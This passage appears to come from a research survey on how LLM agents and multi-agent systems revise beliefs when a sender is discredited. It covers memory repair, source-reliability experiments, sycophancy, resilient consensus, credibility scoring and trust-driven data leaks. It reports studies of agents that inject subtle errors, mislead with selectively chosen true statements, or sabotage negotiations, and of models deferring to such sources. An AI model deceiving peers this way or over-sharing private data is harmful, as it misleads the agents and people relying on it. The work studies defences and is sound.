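Re-reading only the pharmacy documents used the fewest tokens at every record length. With the longest records, it used about 5% as many tokens as re-reading everything. The records were lengthened with non-pharmacy documents, which this method never processed, whereas every memory system first had to extract facts from them. Chu acknowledges that the design largely guaranteed this outcome. The gap would be smaller if the pharmacy documents were also long.

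The accuracy results are less clear. No method listed a drug from a revoked document in 288 attempts. After a change of dose, re-reading gave the new dose for all 13 patients with both models, while targeted repair gave it for nine with one model and eight with the other. In every case that repair missed, the new dose was in the prompt but the model omitted it from its answer. But re-reading omitted other drugs more often, and a follow-up with tests chosen in advance found no significant difference. The study used two small models and few patients.

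If the planner has kept the original messages with their senders' names, it can re-read all but the scout's and form its beliefs again. It needs no influence graph, and an undeclared copy of the scout's claim in an old summary doesn't matter because the planner ignores the summary. Chu didn't set out to test this advantage. Re-reading doesn't remove claims that another agent repeated from the scout, and it can't retract a message already sent to the town. It also takes a lot of computation once the planner has thousands of messages.

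### Noticing a change and getting the new answer right

An agent can withdraw an outdated item without replacing it correctly. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the two steps separately. In its simulated records, an assistant stores values such as a person's "important contacts", defined by how many one-off meetings each contact has recently had with that person. The person then changes the definition.

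One version of the assistant never noticed the change, and 7.5% of its answers about the affected values were right. Another noticed nearly every change and asked the language model to work out the value again. It was right 6.7% of the time. Xu and colleagues express overall accuracy on the changed values as

(1 − m)·r + m·a

where m is the share of changes the memory misses, r is its accuracy when it works out a new value, and a is its accuracy when it doesn't. Reducing m helps only if r is higher than a.

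The four openly available models tested calculated at most 25% of these changed values correctly, while an exact calculation got at least 91% right. Having the model write a small program to calculate the value closed most of the gap. The planner should therefore recompute an arrival time with its routing program rather than ask a model to revise the old estimate to exclude the scout's report. If it can't reliably rebuild an item, leaving that item out of use is safer.

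### Starting from a bad record or a bad sender

In every system described here, withdrawal begins with something other than a loss of trust in a sender.

| System | What starts a withdrawal |
|---|---|
| MemoRepair | Someone deletes or corrects an item, or a tool changes |
| MemTX | Someone revokes a record, or a transaction fails |
| Chu's repair methods | Someone revokes or replaces a document |
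| Tether | The memory records that something has failed or has a newer version |

If the depot turned out to be dry, any of these systems would withdraw the fuel report and whatever depends on it. None would then re-evaluate the scout's bridge report, because it doesn't derive from the fuel report, even though the same scout sent both. MemTX comes close, since every record has a source with an authority weight. But it uses the weight only when deciding whether to commit a claim, so lowering the scout's weight at that point would affect only later commit decisions (forward-only updating).

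Wang and colleagues mention other defences that trace a stored memory back to its origin and refuse an action that rests on an untrusted source. These defences take the sender into account when deciding whether to block an action, but they don't revise what the agent believes.

Extending these systems to senders looks fairly easy in principle. MemoRepair can start from any set of invalid items, so the planner could give it every message from the scout. In Tether, each report could list the scout as a dependency, so discrediting the scout would make all its reports unsettled. If someone took over the scout's radio on Tuesday, the planner could record the scout before and after the takeover as two versions. Tether would need one change, because it currently treats anything based on an older version as unsettled, which would include the reports the real scout sent before the takeover.

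The planner would still have to decide when to start withdrawing reports. A record is either revoked or not, whereas trust in the scout falls by degrees and may fall on only one subject. Suppose 40 stored reports on yes-or-no questions come from this morning's patrol. At the level of 0.63 that the depot left for the bridge, about 25 are probably true. Withdrawing all 40 would remove about 15 false claims, but also about 25 true ones until the planner could check them. The planner would lose much less by marking the reports as unsettled and checking only those that the current plan relies on.

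These systems also have no rule for deciding which records to withdraw when trust in the scout falls. Without such a rule, whether the dry tanks affect the planner's view of the bridge depends on how the language model handles the two reports when both are in its prompt.

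## Do language models re-weigh a discredited sender?

Suppose the planner is a language model, and its prompt contains the scout's two reports and the news that the tanks are dry. To re-evaluate the bridge report, the model must let a sender's reliability affect how much it believes a report, lower its estimate of that reliability after a failure, and apply the lower estimate to claims it has already accepted. There is a good deal of evidence on the first ability, some on the second, and mostly indirect evidence on the third.

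### Using a stated reliability

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 on multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly. They added a claim supporting a wrong answer and a sentence saying how often the claim's source had been right before. The models adopted the wrong answer more often as the stated accuracy rose.

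So these models take stated reliability into account, but they may give it too much or too little weight. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) reports a similar test on four model families. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the models deferred to the wrong answer at each stated accuracy.

| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.6 | 2.1 | 20.3 |
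| Gemma | 1.3 | 8.8 | 58.6 |
| GPT | 7.4 | 7.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen | 27.3 | 28.2 | 25.9 |

Gemma responded strongly to a source's stated accuracy, while Qwen followed a source described as 20% accurate about as often as one described as 90% accurate.

Bayes' theorem gives a benchmark for how much a model should respond to a source's answer. Suppose a question has four options, and a source names the right one with probability p and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. Its answer multiplies the odds of the option it names by 3p/(1 − p). This factor is 27 for a source that is right 90% of the time and 1 for a source that is right 25% of the time, whose answer carries no information. If the source is never right, the option it names must be wrong. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) uses a Bayesian benchmark to judge how Gemma and Qwen models respond to a source's declared accuracy. The source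 names the same answer each time, so only the declared accuracy varies.

Stated reliability may also lose its effect once a claim has passed through an agent's memory. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) found that memory software rewrote casual, hedged remarks as confident facts, which agents then acted on. It made no difference whether the stored claim named a source, named none or carried a forged official label. The confidence of the wording did matter, although most models treated "reportedly" like a flat assertion. A planner that stores "the scout thinks the bridge may be open" as "the bridge is open" therefore loses both the source of the claim and the scout's uncertainty about it.

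### Learning reliability from past answers

The planner usually isn't told how reliable the scout is and has to work it out from the scout's record. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave a small model two peers, one always right and one always wrong. The model saw five earlier rounds of their answers, then a new question with both peers' answers. A model that identified the reliable peer and copied it would score 100%.

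The table gives accuracy on mathematics questions for one of the models, Qwen 2.5-3B. It scored 51.4% without peers. The training rewarded correct final answers.

| Condition | Peers give answers only | Peers also give reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.6% | 56.7% |
| After training | 73.0% | 86.5% |
| After training, peers swap roles on the new question | 62.2% | 81.1% |
| After training, both peers wrong on the new question | 5.4% | 48.7% |

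The third row tests whether the model uses the peers' records. When the peers swap roles, the one with the perfect record is wrong, so a model that relied on records should do very badly. The model lost only 5 to 11 points, which suggests it mostly chose between the two new answers on their apparent merits. It still depended on the peers, since its accuracy collapsed when both were wrong.

Zhou and colleagues then split the task in two. The model first sees only the history and writes a profile of each peer. It then gets the new question and the profiles, but not the history. When training also rewarded the model for naming the reliable peer, accuracy rose to 81.1% with answers only and to 100% with reasoning. Adding the same reward without splitting the task lowered accuracy from 73.0% to 62.2% with answers only, because the model learned to guess the reliable peer from clues in the new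 question.

Larger models benefited without any training. On a set of only 40 difficult science questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 90% alone and up to 100% with one accurate peer and three deceptive ones. When the peers swapped roles, Gemini 3 Flash lost more than 40% of its accuracy under the two-stage method. The drop confirms that the model was using the record and shows how much damage a peer with a good record can do once it becomes unreliable. Σ-Mem, which keeps such records outside the prompt, has the same weakness for a while after a sender changes.

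### Is following a credible source sycophancy?

In *factual sycophancy*, a model endorses a claim because the user appears to believe it, even though the model would otherwise recognise it as false. The usual explanation is that training on human ratings rewards agreement. Shapira and colleagues argue that it is a failure of a more general and useful process, in which a model revises its answers as new information enters its prompt.

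Their evidence is fairly good. Credible sources moved the models more than the user's opinion did. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. Telling a model that only a private grader, not the user, would see its answer made little difference. In open models, removing a small set of weights that supported sycophancy also weakened the models' response to corrections from reliable sources. But the models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, so the user's position has some effect of its own.

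Whether an agent should follow a source depends on the evidence it has at the time. Suppose the planner is 80% sure that a bridge is closed, and a source that is right 90% of the time says it is open. The odds that it is open rise from 1:4 to 9:4, so the planner should be 69% confident that it is open. Even if the source is wrong this time, the planner reasoned correctly. In experiments where the source always backs a wrong answer, such an update counts as a failure. Shapira and colleagues therefore hold that an update should be judged by the evidence the model had when it made it.

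Reducing sycophancy can also reduce useful updating. In a test where half the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When the same suggestions came from a credible source, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 looks less sycophantic, but it also updated less when it had good reason to. Prompts that warned only against deferring to the user also lowered adoption from credible sources, and for these frontier models the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87. A planner trained to resist suggestions might also ignore a message that the scout is unreliable.

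### Lowering trust by the right amount

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tests whether models change how they treat a partner after it succeeds or fails. In each of 324 scenarios, a model decides three times whether to delegate work to an imperfect partner, check it, help with it or do something else. The rules state all the probabilities and costs, so Chu and Huang could calculate which choice has the lowest expected cost, including its effect on later decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol made that choice all three times in 96.9% of the scenarios. The other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%.

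The most useful test used 36 pairs of histories that differed in the evidence or the rules behind it. Claude Sonnet 5 always changed or kept its choice when it should have, but both choices were optimal in only 86.1% of the pairs. In one scenario, the best response to a partner's success is a basic contract, and the best response to a failure is one that pays for performance. Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash responded to the evidence but chose too much protection in both cases, with the performance contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure.

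Most models also checked too often. In 32 scenarios where testing a partner wasn't worth the cost, Gemini tested in 26 and Sonnet in 29. In one case, six of the seven models bought a test that cost 0.30 and saved only 0.046 in expected later losses. Similarly, before the depot, the planner's half-hour drone inspection wasn't worth the delay, but most of these models would probably have sent the drone anyway.

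A model can also judge a partner correctly and then fail to act on it. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, had five agents negotiate a series of projects, each needing four votes. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. After each game, the others updated a trust score for every counterpart. In one version, they did this by counting good and bad behaviour, much as the planner counts true and false reports. They identified the saboteur within a few games, but this alone didn't significantly improve their results. Agreement rose by up to 23 percentage points only when the prompt explained how to use the scores.

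Some agents accepted deals worth less to them than walking away, so more agreements aren't always better. More importantly for the planner, the agents carried only the scores from one game to the next, not the transcripts, so they could adjust how much they trusted a sender's later messages but could not re-evaluate what it had said in earlier games.

### Catching a liar and clearing an honest sender

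A sudden change in what a sender reports may mean that the sender has become unreliable or that the world has changed. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, built a game in which the reports alone can't distinguish the two. One of two buttons pays a point, and a reporter announces the result of each press. After round four, the paying button may switch, the reporter may start reporting the opposite of every result, or both, or neither. The model then sees the true result of one later round beside the reporter's claim about it. If they match, the reporter is honest, because a lying reporter lies in every round after the fourth.

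| Model | Calls a lying reporter a liar | Calls an honest one a liar, nothing changed | Calls an honest one a liar, buttons switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93–94% | 16% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 38% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.6% | 26% | 48% |

The false accusations depended partly on irrelevant details. The round the check covered affected the Qwen models' verdicts, while Llama's depended more on which letter stood for "honest".

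Nik Khah has several reservations about these numbers. Under a strict reading of the rules fixed before the experiment, the 38% is the only valid rate among the four false-accusation rates for the two largest models, because the model that produced it was always right on the same histories when the prompt stated the answer. On some of the other prompts, the models too often gave the wrong verdict even when told the answer. The study also used a single set of 64 games and made the models answer with one letter, without room to reason. The models are about two years old, so newer ones that reason before answering might do much better.

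If the 38% did carry over to the planner, an accusation would be weak evidence of lying where most senders are honest. Suppose one sender in ten is lying, and the planner catches every liar but also accuses 38% of the honest senders. Only about 23% of the accused would be liars, so a planner that withdrew every accused sender's reports would mostly be withdrawing honest ones.

### When a correction leaves the claim at work

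People often keep using information after accepting a correction, which psychologists call the *continued influence effect*. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the continued influence effect*, had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said that a closet had contained paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Readers who remembered the correction still used the paint and gas to explain features of the fire, such as the thick smoke. The effect was weaker when the correction came with another explanation for the fire, such as arson.

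That remedy isn't available when a report has only been undercut, like the scout's report about the bridge. People's memory for sources makes this harder. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites research from 1951 which found that people discount what an untrustworthy source says when they first hear it, but discount it less over time.

Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, looked for a similar effect inside eight language models. In their dialogues, a user asks for something like a booking and later changes one detail. The researchers hid the original mention from the model's later processing and measured how this changed the relative probability of the old and new values. Just after the change, the new mention had more influence in every model. Four turns later, four models depended more on the old mention, and the other four showed no clear difference. In every model, hiding the old mention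 still lowered the odds of the old value by a factor of more than a hundred.

This doesn't mean that the models usually gave the old answer, because hiding the only mention of a value naturally makes that value less likely. The effect was also less than half as strong after a change as when the value was still current. A separate test measured the models' choices directly, using pairs of dialogues that differed only in which of two values was current. The weakest model chose correctly in both dialogues for 3% of pairs and the best, Llama-70B, for 72%. But these users had changed their minds rather than been discredited, and the replacement value was always available.

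*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a suggested answer can control a model's final answer even after the model has checked the suggestion and rejected it in writing. So if the planner writes "the scout is unreliable, so I will disregard its reports", one should still check which bridge it chooses.

### Are models easier to mislead than to correct?

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four open models answer 2,500 questions, then showed them the answers of six simulated peers and asked again. When the peers' answers were mixed, the models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers and corrected 32.7% of their wrong ones. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers, an increase of 47 percentage points. When all six were right, the models corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers, an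 increase of 19 points.

I think the comparison exaggerates the difference. In the mixed group, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the right answer already had the most votes. This would protect correct answers and help fix wrong ones even without unanimous peers. Comparing the two unanimous groups gives a much smaller gap, 62.9% against 51.5%. Qwen2.5-7B followed a unanimous group more than 95% of the time, whether the group was right or wrong. Qu and colleagues note that the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder, and that the peers gave no reasons for their answers.

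The result still gives some reason to doubt that a correction alone will undo a false report. *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025) similarly found that telling models to correct misinformation in a mathematics problem was not enough. But neither experiment tests what happens when the original sender loses credibility.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would let a model use a sender's claim, then show the model that the sender was wrong about something else and check whether it reconsiders the first claim. Searches of preprints up to October 2026 found no such experiment, so re-evaluation, the ability the planner needs most, appears to be untested in language models.

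The nearest result comes from a second question in Nik Khah's game, whose last two rounds use a new pair of buttons that the verified check never covers. As with the depot and the bridge, only the sender links the check to the new buttons. Both Qwen models could say that the reporter was lying, but when asked which new button paid, they relied on the reporter's claim more than 80% of the time. Llama acted on its verdict more often, though still less than half the time. However, the check and all the reports arrived in one prompt, so the models had not already accepted the reports when they learned about the lie. The models were also asked for the verdict and the button in separate prompts, and a model that had just written "the reporter is lying" might choose differently.

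Abouzahra (2026), in *NAQD Env*, tested whether models withdraw planned actions when the evidence for them fails. The prompts state which actions depend on which evidence, and some actions have independent support and should stay in place. Three small open models withdrew at most 6% of the actions they should have withdrawn. Further training raised one model's share of correct decisions from about half to between 83% and 92%, so the task is at least partly learnable. But the prompts always say which evidence has failed, whereas the planner would have to infer from the dry tanks that the bridge report had lost support.

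A simple experiment could use the convoy example. In one version, the model reads both of the scout's reports, chooses a route, and then learns that the tanks are dry. In another, it learns about the tanks before it reads the bridge report. Its final confidence in the bridge should be the same in both, about 0.63 on the figures used so far. A forward-only model would stay near 0.86 in the first version. In a third version, someone other than the scout sends the false fuel report, and learning that it is false should not change the model's confidence in the bridge.

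There is some reason to expect a model to re-weigh a discredited sender well, because it can reread its whole prompt each time it answers and doesn't have to keep its old estimate. But by then the prompt also contains the model's own plan, which presents the open bridge as a fact.

### True reports that mislead

All these tests assume that an unreliable sender eventually says something false. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* that a sender can mislead a model using only true statements. They had one model select and arrange truthful fragments about six news events to suggest a rumour without asserting it. In one case, a count of 13 people appeared next to reports of hostages in a café, and the model that read the fragments concluded that there were 13 hostages.

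Across 1,090 rumours, twelve of the fourteen models tested accepted the suggested claim more than 65% of the time. A majority vote of five agents still accepted more than half of the claims, as did a judge that read the agents' reports. The experiment measured whether models accepted claims that the evidence didn't establish, so an accepted claim wasn't necessarily false.

Checking each statement for accuracy won't catch a sender that misleads by choosing which true things to report. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) makes the same point about a single truthful statement, which can pass a factuality check and still reverse a correct decision. A reliability record based on accuracy misses the problem too, since a scout that sends 40 true but carefully chosen reports gets an estimated reliability of 41/42, or 0.98.

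The planner can allow for selective reporting by asking how likely the scout was to send a message if the bridge were closed. Suppose the scout checks four independent signs of an open bridge, such as fresh tyre tracks. Each is present 70% of the time if the bridge is open and 40% of the time if it is closed. If the scout had picked one sign in advance and found it present, the planner's belief that the bridge is open would rise from 0.5 to 0.64. If the scout instead checks all four and reports only one that it finds, it will have something to report 99% of the time if the bridge is open and 87% of the time if it is closed, so the message raises the belief only to 0.53.

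When a planner discovers this kind of selection, it should respond differently than it would to an error. The tyre tracks are real, so the planner should keep that report and reconsider what it inferred from it. Hu and colleagues built a monitor along these lines, which looks for a post that directly supports the conclusion and warns the model if there is none. The warnings raised decision accuracy by 5.6 to 29 percentage points across the four models tested.

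## Does filtering by trust make a group of agents more robust?

The examples so far have mostly concerned one planner's beliefs, but in a group, a false report can also reach agents that have never dealt with its sender. A group is *robust* if it still performs well when some of its members err or deceive. A filter can reduce robustness by letting false claims through or by discarding true ones. If a group ignored every message, liars couldn't mislead it, but its planner could never move past a probability of 0.5 for a bridge it hadn't seen.

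### Dropping extreme values

Some filters use only the value sent, regardless of who sent it. In *resilient consensus*, which engineers use for networks of sensors and robots, agents repeatedly exchange numbers and move towards agreement even though a few agents send false ones. A common rule assumes that at most f agents are faulty. In each round, every agent takes the values it has, including its own, drops the f highest and the f lowest, and adopts the average of the rest.

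Suppose seven agents need to agree on the depth of a ford near the bridge, and the trucks can wade at most 55 cm. Five honest agents estimate 60, 62, 64, 66 and 68 cm. The other two are faulty, so f = 2 and each agent averages the middle three of the seven values.

| The two faulty agents report | Plain average | Average after trimming |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 48.6 cm | 62 cm |
| 10 and 200 | 75.7 cm | 64 cm |
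| 200 and 200 | 102.9 cm | 66 cm |

If the agents took a plain average, two reports of 10 cm would send the trucks into water too deep for them. Trimming keeps every honest agent's result between 62 and 66 cm, even if the faulty agents tell some agents 10 cm and others 200 cm. The honest estimates start 8 cm apart, are at most 4 cm apart after one round, and get closer with further rounds.

Trimming works only if the group has allowed for enough faulty agents. If a third agent also reports 10 cm, and the four honest ones estimate 60, 62, 66 and 68, trimming two values from each end leaves 10, 60 and 62. These average 44 cm, so the trucks drive in.

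The faulty agents must also make up less than a third of the group if they can tell different agents different things. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives this classical limit as f < n/3, where f is the number of faulty agents and n is the size of the group. Two faulty agents in a group of six are exactly a third, which is too many. Suppose two of the honest agents estimate 60 cm and the other two 68 cm. If the faulty agents send 10 cm to the first pair and 200 cm to the second, trimming leaves the first pair at 60 cm and the second at 68 cm, so they never agree. If every faulty agent has to send everyone the same value, an honest majority is enough, because all the honest agents then trim the same list.

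A sparse network also needs enough links between its parts to reach agreement. Suppose eight agents, all honest, form two clusters of four, one estimating 60 cm and the other 68 cm. Each agent hears from everyone in its own cluster but from only two members of the other. With f = 2, every agent drops both outside values as extremes, so the clusters never agree.

Even when all these conditions hold, trimming guarantees only that the result lies within the range of the honest estimates. If all five honest agents copy their figures from one broken gauge, they will agree on a wrong depth. If a dam upstream releases water and only one agent has measured the ford since, at 140 cm, the others will discard the only good measurement.

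### Weighing members by their record

A reputation filter could keep that measurement if the agent that sent it had a good record. It could also reduce the influence of agents known to send false reports. If the planner gave the two faulty agents a tenth of the weight of the others, the average would be 61.9 cm despite their reports of 10 cm. But on the first day the filter has no records to use, so all seven agents have equal weight and the average is 48.6 cm.

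Barber and Kim (2003), in *Soft Security*, tested two ways of building such records. In *direct trust revision*, an agent lowers its trust in a source according to how much incorrect information the source seems to have supplied. The agent judges this against the beliefs it reaches after combining its sources. In *recommended trust revision*, it also learns from what other agents tell it about the source. The "soft" in the title means there is no central authority. *A Social Mechanism of Reputation Management in Electronic Communities* uses the same term and explains that the agents police themselves through reputation.

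Barber and Kim measured how long an agent's belief took to get halfway to the true value, how far it overshot, and how large an error remained once it had settled. They found a trade-off between reacting quickly to changes and resisting noise. Combining the two methods can improve performance, but it takes more computation and more messages.

The trade-off comes from how quickly trust changes. Suppose trust moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 1 after each true report and towards 0 after each false one. If a scout with trust of 1 starts lying and the fraction is a half, one false report cuts its trust to 0.5. If the fraction is a tenth, it takes seven false reports for trust to fall below 0.5. But an honest scout with trust of 1 that makes a single mistake also drops to 0.5 under the faster rule, and only to 0.9 under the slower one.

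### Credibility scores for language models

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, tested a reputation filter on teams in which liars outnumbered honest agents. Each team had five small language models, and prompts told three of them to inject subtle errors. After every question, a separate judge model graded the team's answer from −1 to 1 and estimated how much each agent had contributed to it. The system then updated each agent's credibility score:

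new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × grade)

where η sets the size of the step. With η = 0.5, an agent that has a score of 0.5 and contributes 0.4 to a completely wrong answer drops to 0.4. A coordinating model sees the scores when it combines the agents' answers to the next question.

The table gives accuracy with these scores on school mathematics (GSM8K) and open research questions. Brackets show the change in percentage points from the same coordinator without scores. The agents communicated either over random links or along a chain ordered by credibility.

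| Model | Mathematics, random links | Mathematics, chain | Research questions, random links | Research questions, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.5% (+8) | 43% (+20) | 52% (+51) | 84% (+20) |
| Mistral 7B | 12% (+6) | 13% (+11) | 86% (+14) | 77% (−7) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.5% (+10.5) | 60% (+10) | 59% (+17) | 90% (+5) |

The scores helped in all but one of these cases. I put little weight on the 51-point gain, because it implies that the coordinator without scores was right about 1% of the time. Another test used multiple-choice questions in mathematics and statistics and varied the number of liars from one to four. Accuracy stayed near 31% with scores and never exceeded 24% without them.

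A simple majority vote still did better than the scores on GSM8K, although most of the voters were supposed to be adversaries. Some of these adversaries switched to the right answer during the discussion, which made the vote more accurate. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the scores' weaker result to errors in judging who contributed what to a mathematical argument.

The method depends heavily on its judge. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.2 3B as the judge, Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 54%. On 50 programming problems, which GPT-4o mini also graded poorly, a single agent was right 32% of the time before any discussion, while the team with credibility scores was right at most 16% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that giving the task directly to a stronger judge might work better than using a team.

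The update also makes it hard for a discredited agent to recover. An agent with a score of 0.05 gains only 0.01 from contributing 0.4 to a perfect answer, again with η = 0.5. Each new score affects only later questions (forward-only updating), so the experiment doesn't measure what a group would gain by revisiting answers that a saboteur had already influenced.

### Faulty agents that don't lie

Zheng and colleagues report that groups of seven language models often reached the right answer even when six members were "malicious", far beyond the classical limit of one third. But the malicious agents were just weaker models. In the first experiment, the honest agents were GPT-4o mini and the malicious ones were GPT-3.5-turbo. The prompts listed for this experiment contain instructions to solve the problem but none to lie.

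The researchers picked ten questions per task on which the stronger model did well and the weaker one did badly. Even so, 63% to 71% of the answers to the mathematics questions were right before the agents exchanged any messages. If all six malicious agents had always been wrong, at most 14% of the answers would have been right. The comparison with traditional agents is also uneven, because the baseline in the main table has two faulty agents and the language-model groups have six.

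In a second, harder experiment, the six weaker agents were wrong on every question and the one stronger agent was right. Each agent adopted a neighbour's answer if the neighbour was more confident, and the group then chose the answer with the highest average confidence. To measure confidence, the researchers trained a classifier to predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer was correct. Every agent in a fully connected group ended up with the right answer.

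The models' own stated confidence was less useful. On a safety task, using it reduced the share of correct answers from 17% to 4% when a weak agent was at the centre of a star-shaped network. Stated confidence would be even worse against a deliberate liar, which can always claim to be certain. The classifier avoids that problem but needs access to every agent's activations. It was also trained on honest mistakes, so it might not detect a lie.

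### Choosing whom to hear from

A group can also use trust to decide who talks to whom. In *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus*, Gou and Liu (2026) describe DySCo, in which each agent hears from only a few others per round. A sender is more likely to be chosen if it has been reliable, is confident, disagrees with the receiver and has a relevant role, and less likely if its messages are longer. The final vote also weights each answer by trust and confidence.

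Gou and Liu tested six copies of GPT-3.5-turbo on 300 questions from GSM8K. In the last three rows of the table, each agent heard from at most two others.

| Communication | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 72.3% | 400 |
| Everyone hears everyone | 82.0% | 14,800 |
| Random senders | 80.5% | 4,200 |
| Senders chosen by past trust only | 81.8% | 4,200 |
| DySCo | 84.3% | 4,500 |

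Without trust weights, DySCo's accuracy fell to 81.5%, so trust made some difference. DySCo's advantage over full communication is about seven questions out of 300, though it used less than a third of the tokens. None of the agents was deceptive, so the test measures resistance to ordinary mistakes.

How much an agent is trusted depends partly on whether it agrees with the majority. Suppose the system gives equal weight to this agreement and to a verifier's check of the agent's reasoning. Then an agent that is right but disagrees with the majority ends up with the same trust as one that is wrong but agrees, because the first gains trust only from the check and the second only from agreement. Gou and Liu warn that agents that do well early may come to dominate and that minority lines of reasoning may disappear. They suggest sometimes choosing senders for exploration, which would require extra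 messages and bring in some poor advice.

### When agents advertise their own abilities

In an open network, the planner may have to use a scout it has never worked with. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, compares this to George Akerlof's account of the used-car market. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling and average quality falls. Agents that merely list their skills create a similar problem, because an unreliable scout can publish the same description as a reliable one.

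Mittal proposes a "trust layer" above existing agent protocols. Agents would publish their measured reliability with the evidence for it, callers would test them on tasks with known answers, and the network would record the results. If an agent's underlying model changed, the earlier evidence would expire. The layer works if passing as competent takes an incompetent agent more extra effort than it gains. For example, an incompetent scout has no reason to pretend if passing would bring it work worth 10 units but take 15 units of extra effort.

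In a simulation, reliable agents were right 92% of the time and unreliable ones 55%. Without the layer, almost no agents kept making the effort to be reliable, and average reliability fell to 55%. With the layer, and c set at 1.5 times g, average reliability stayed near 92%. A chain of five agents would give a right answer 5% of the time at 55% reliability, and more than 80% of the time at 92% if checks at each step also caught half of the remaining errors.

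The simulation used no language models, and Mittal chose the reliability figures, so it shows what follows from the theory without testing it. Anyone running a real network would have to find out how hard it is to fake competence, which probably varies a lot between tasks. For example, it is easy to test a scout on a bridge the planner can see, but hard to test its judgement of an unfamiliar mountain pass.

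### More trust and more leaks

Agents that learn to trust the good members of their group may also start telling them too much. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) studies exchanges in which one agent asks another for help with a task that requires only part of what the second agent knows. For example, a project manager needs the total payroll for a budget, but the agent holding the records may also reveal names and salaries. The paper reports 1,488 such exchanges at three levels of trust and counts how often the answer revealed more than the task required.

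| Model | Low trust | Medium trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that trust raises both task success and over-exposure, which they call the trust-vulnerability paradox. The evidence for over-exposure is better, but it is partly circular because the trust setting itself controlled how strictly the agent refused requests and how much detail it gave. The success rates quoted for Llama (5%, 22% and 71%) are identical to its over-exposure rates, so they aren't separate evidence that trust helped the agents finish their work.

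Splitting sensitive information between several agents reduced Llama's exposure rate at high trust from 71% to 38%, but raised it at low trust from 5% to 15%. The extra exchanges between agents counted as slight exposure under the study's strict measure. A guardian agent that checked answers before release brought the exposure rate at high trust down to 36%.

These problems arise when the planner uses one trust value to decide both how far to believe an agent and what to give it. The planner can make the two decisions separately, as with the scout and the fuel truck. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) proposes short-lived, revocable permissions. To get one, an agent needs a high overall trust score and a sufficient score on each condition that matters for that permission. A good record of reports then can't make up for, say, a failed identity check. But the planner would have to renew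 permissions often, and an honest scout could lose access mid-task.

### Telling everyone who heard the claim

Suppose the planner has already told three agents that the north bridge is open. Each told three others, who each told three more, so 39 agents have heard the claim. When the planner loses confidence in the scout, it can write to the three agents it told, but it doesn't know who the others are, so every agent that passed on the claim has to pass on the correction too. If each reaches 90% of the agents it told, the correction gets to about 30 of the 39, and most of the agents it misses are at the end of the chain.

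In its correction, the planner should identify the original report and its sender and say that the claim has lost its support. A recipient that has also heard from a driver who crossed the bridge can then keep believing the bridge is open. If the planner just wrote "the bridge is closed", it would be making a new claim without evidence. Recipients also need to check who sent the correction, because an impostor who can retract reports can do as much damage as one who can send them.

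### Explaining a refusal

The correction may also have to travel back towards the source. Suppose a driver tells the planner that the bridge is open, on the scout's word, and the planner refuses to believe it. In Perrussel and Thévenin's feedback model, the planner names its more reliable sources, as Peter did when he rejected Paul's accusation. What the driver does next depends on how it ranks them:

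- If the driver considers all the named agents less reliable than its own sources, it keeps its belief.
- If a named agent supports the opposite claim and is at least as reliable as the driver's sources, the driver adopts that claim.
- If a named agent supports only disbelief and is at least as reliable, the driver stops believing that the bridge is open but doesn't conclude that it is closed.

Each agent uses its own ranking, so the two can go on disagreeing after an honest exchange. A driver that ranks the scout above everyone else will learn nothing from the planner's reply. If the planner also sent its evidence, such as the depot's delivery log, the driver could lower its own estimate of the scout's reliability.

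The driver also records what it learns under the name of the agent the planner cited, although that agent never contacted the driver. A dishonest planner could exploit this by naming a respected patrol that had said nothing. Signed messages would prevent this, but the planner would then have to keep and forward the originals.

To keep beliefs from shifting forever, the model doesn't let agents pass a change of mind on to third parties. The 36 agents the planner didn't contact would therefore never receive the correction. One compromise is to number each correction and let each agent forward it at most once, which limits the number of messages. Agents may still disagree, and a later correction would need a new number.

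### False claims in cautious wording

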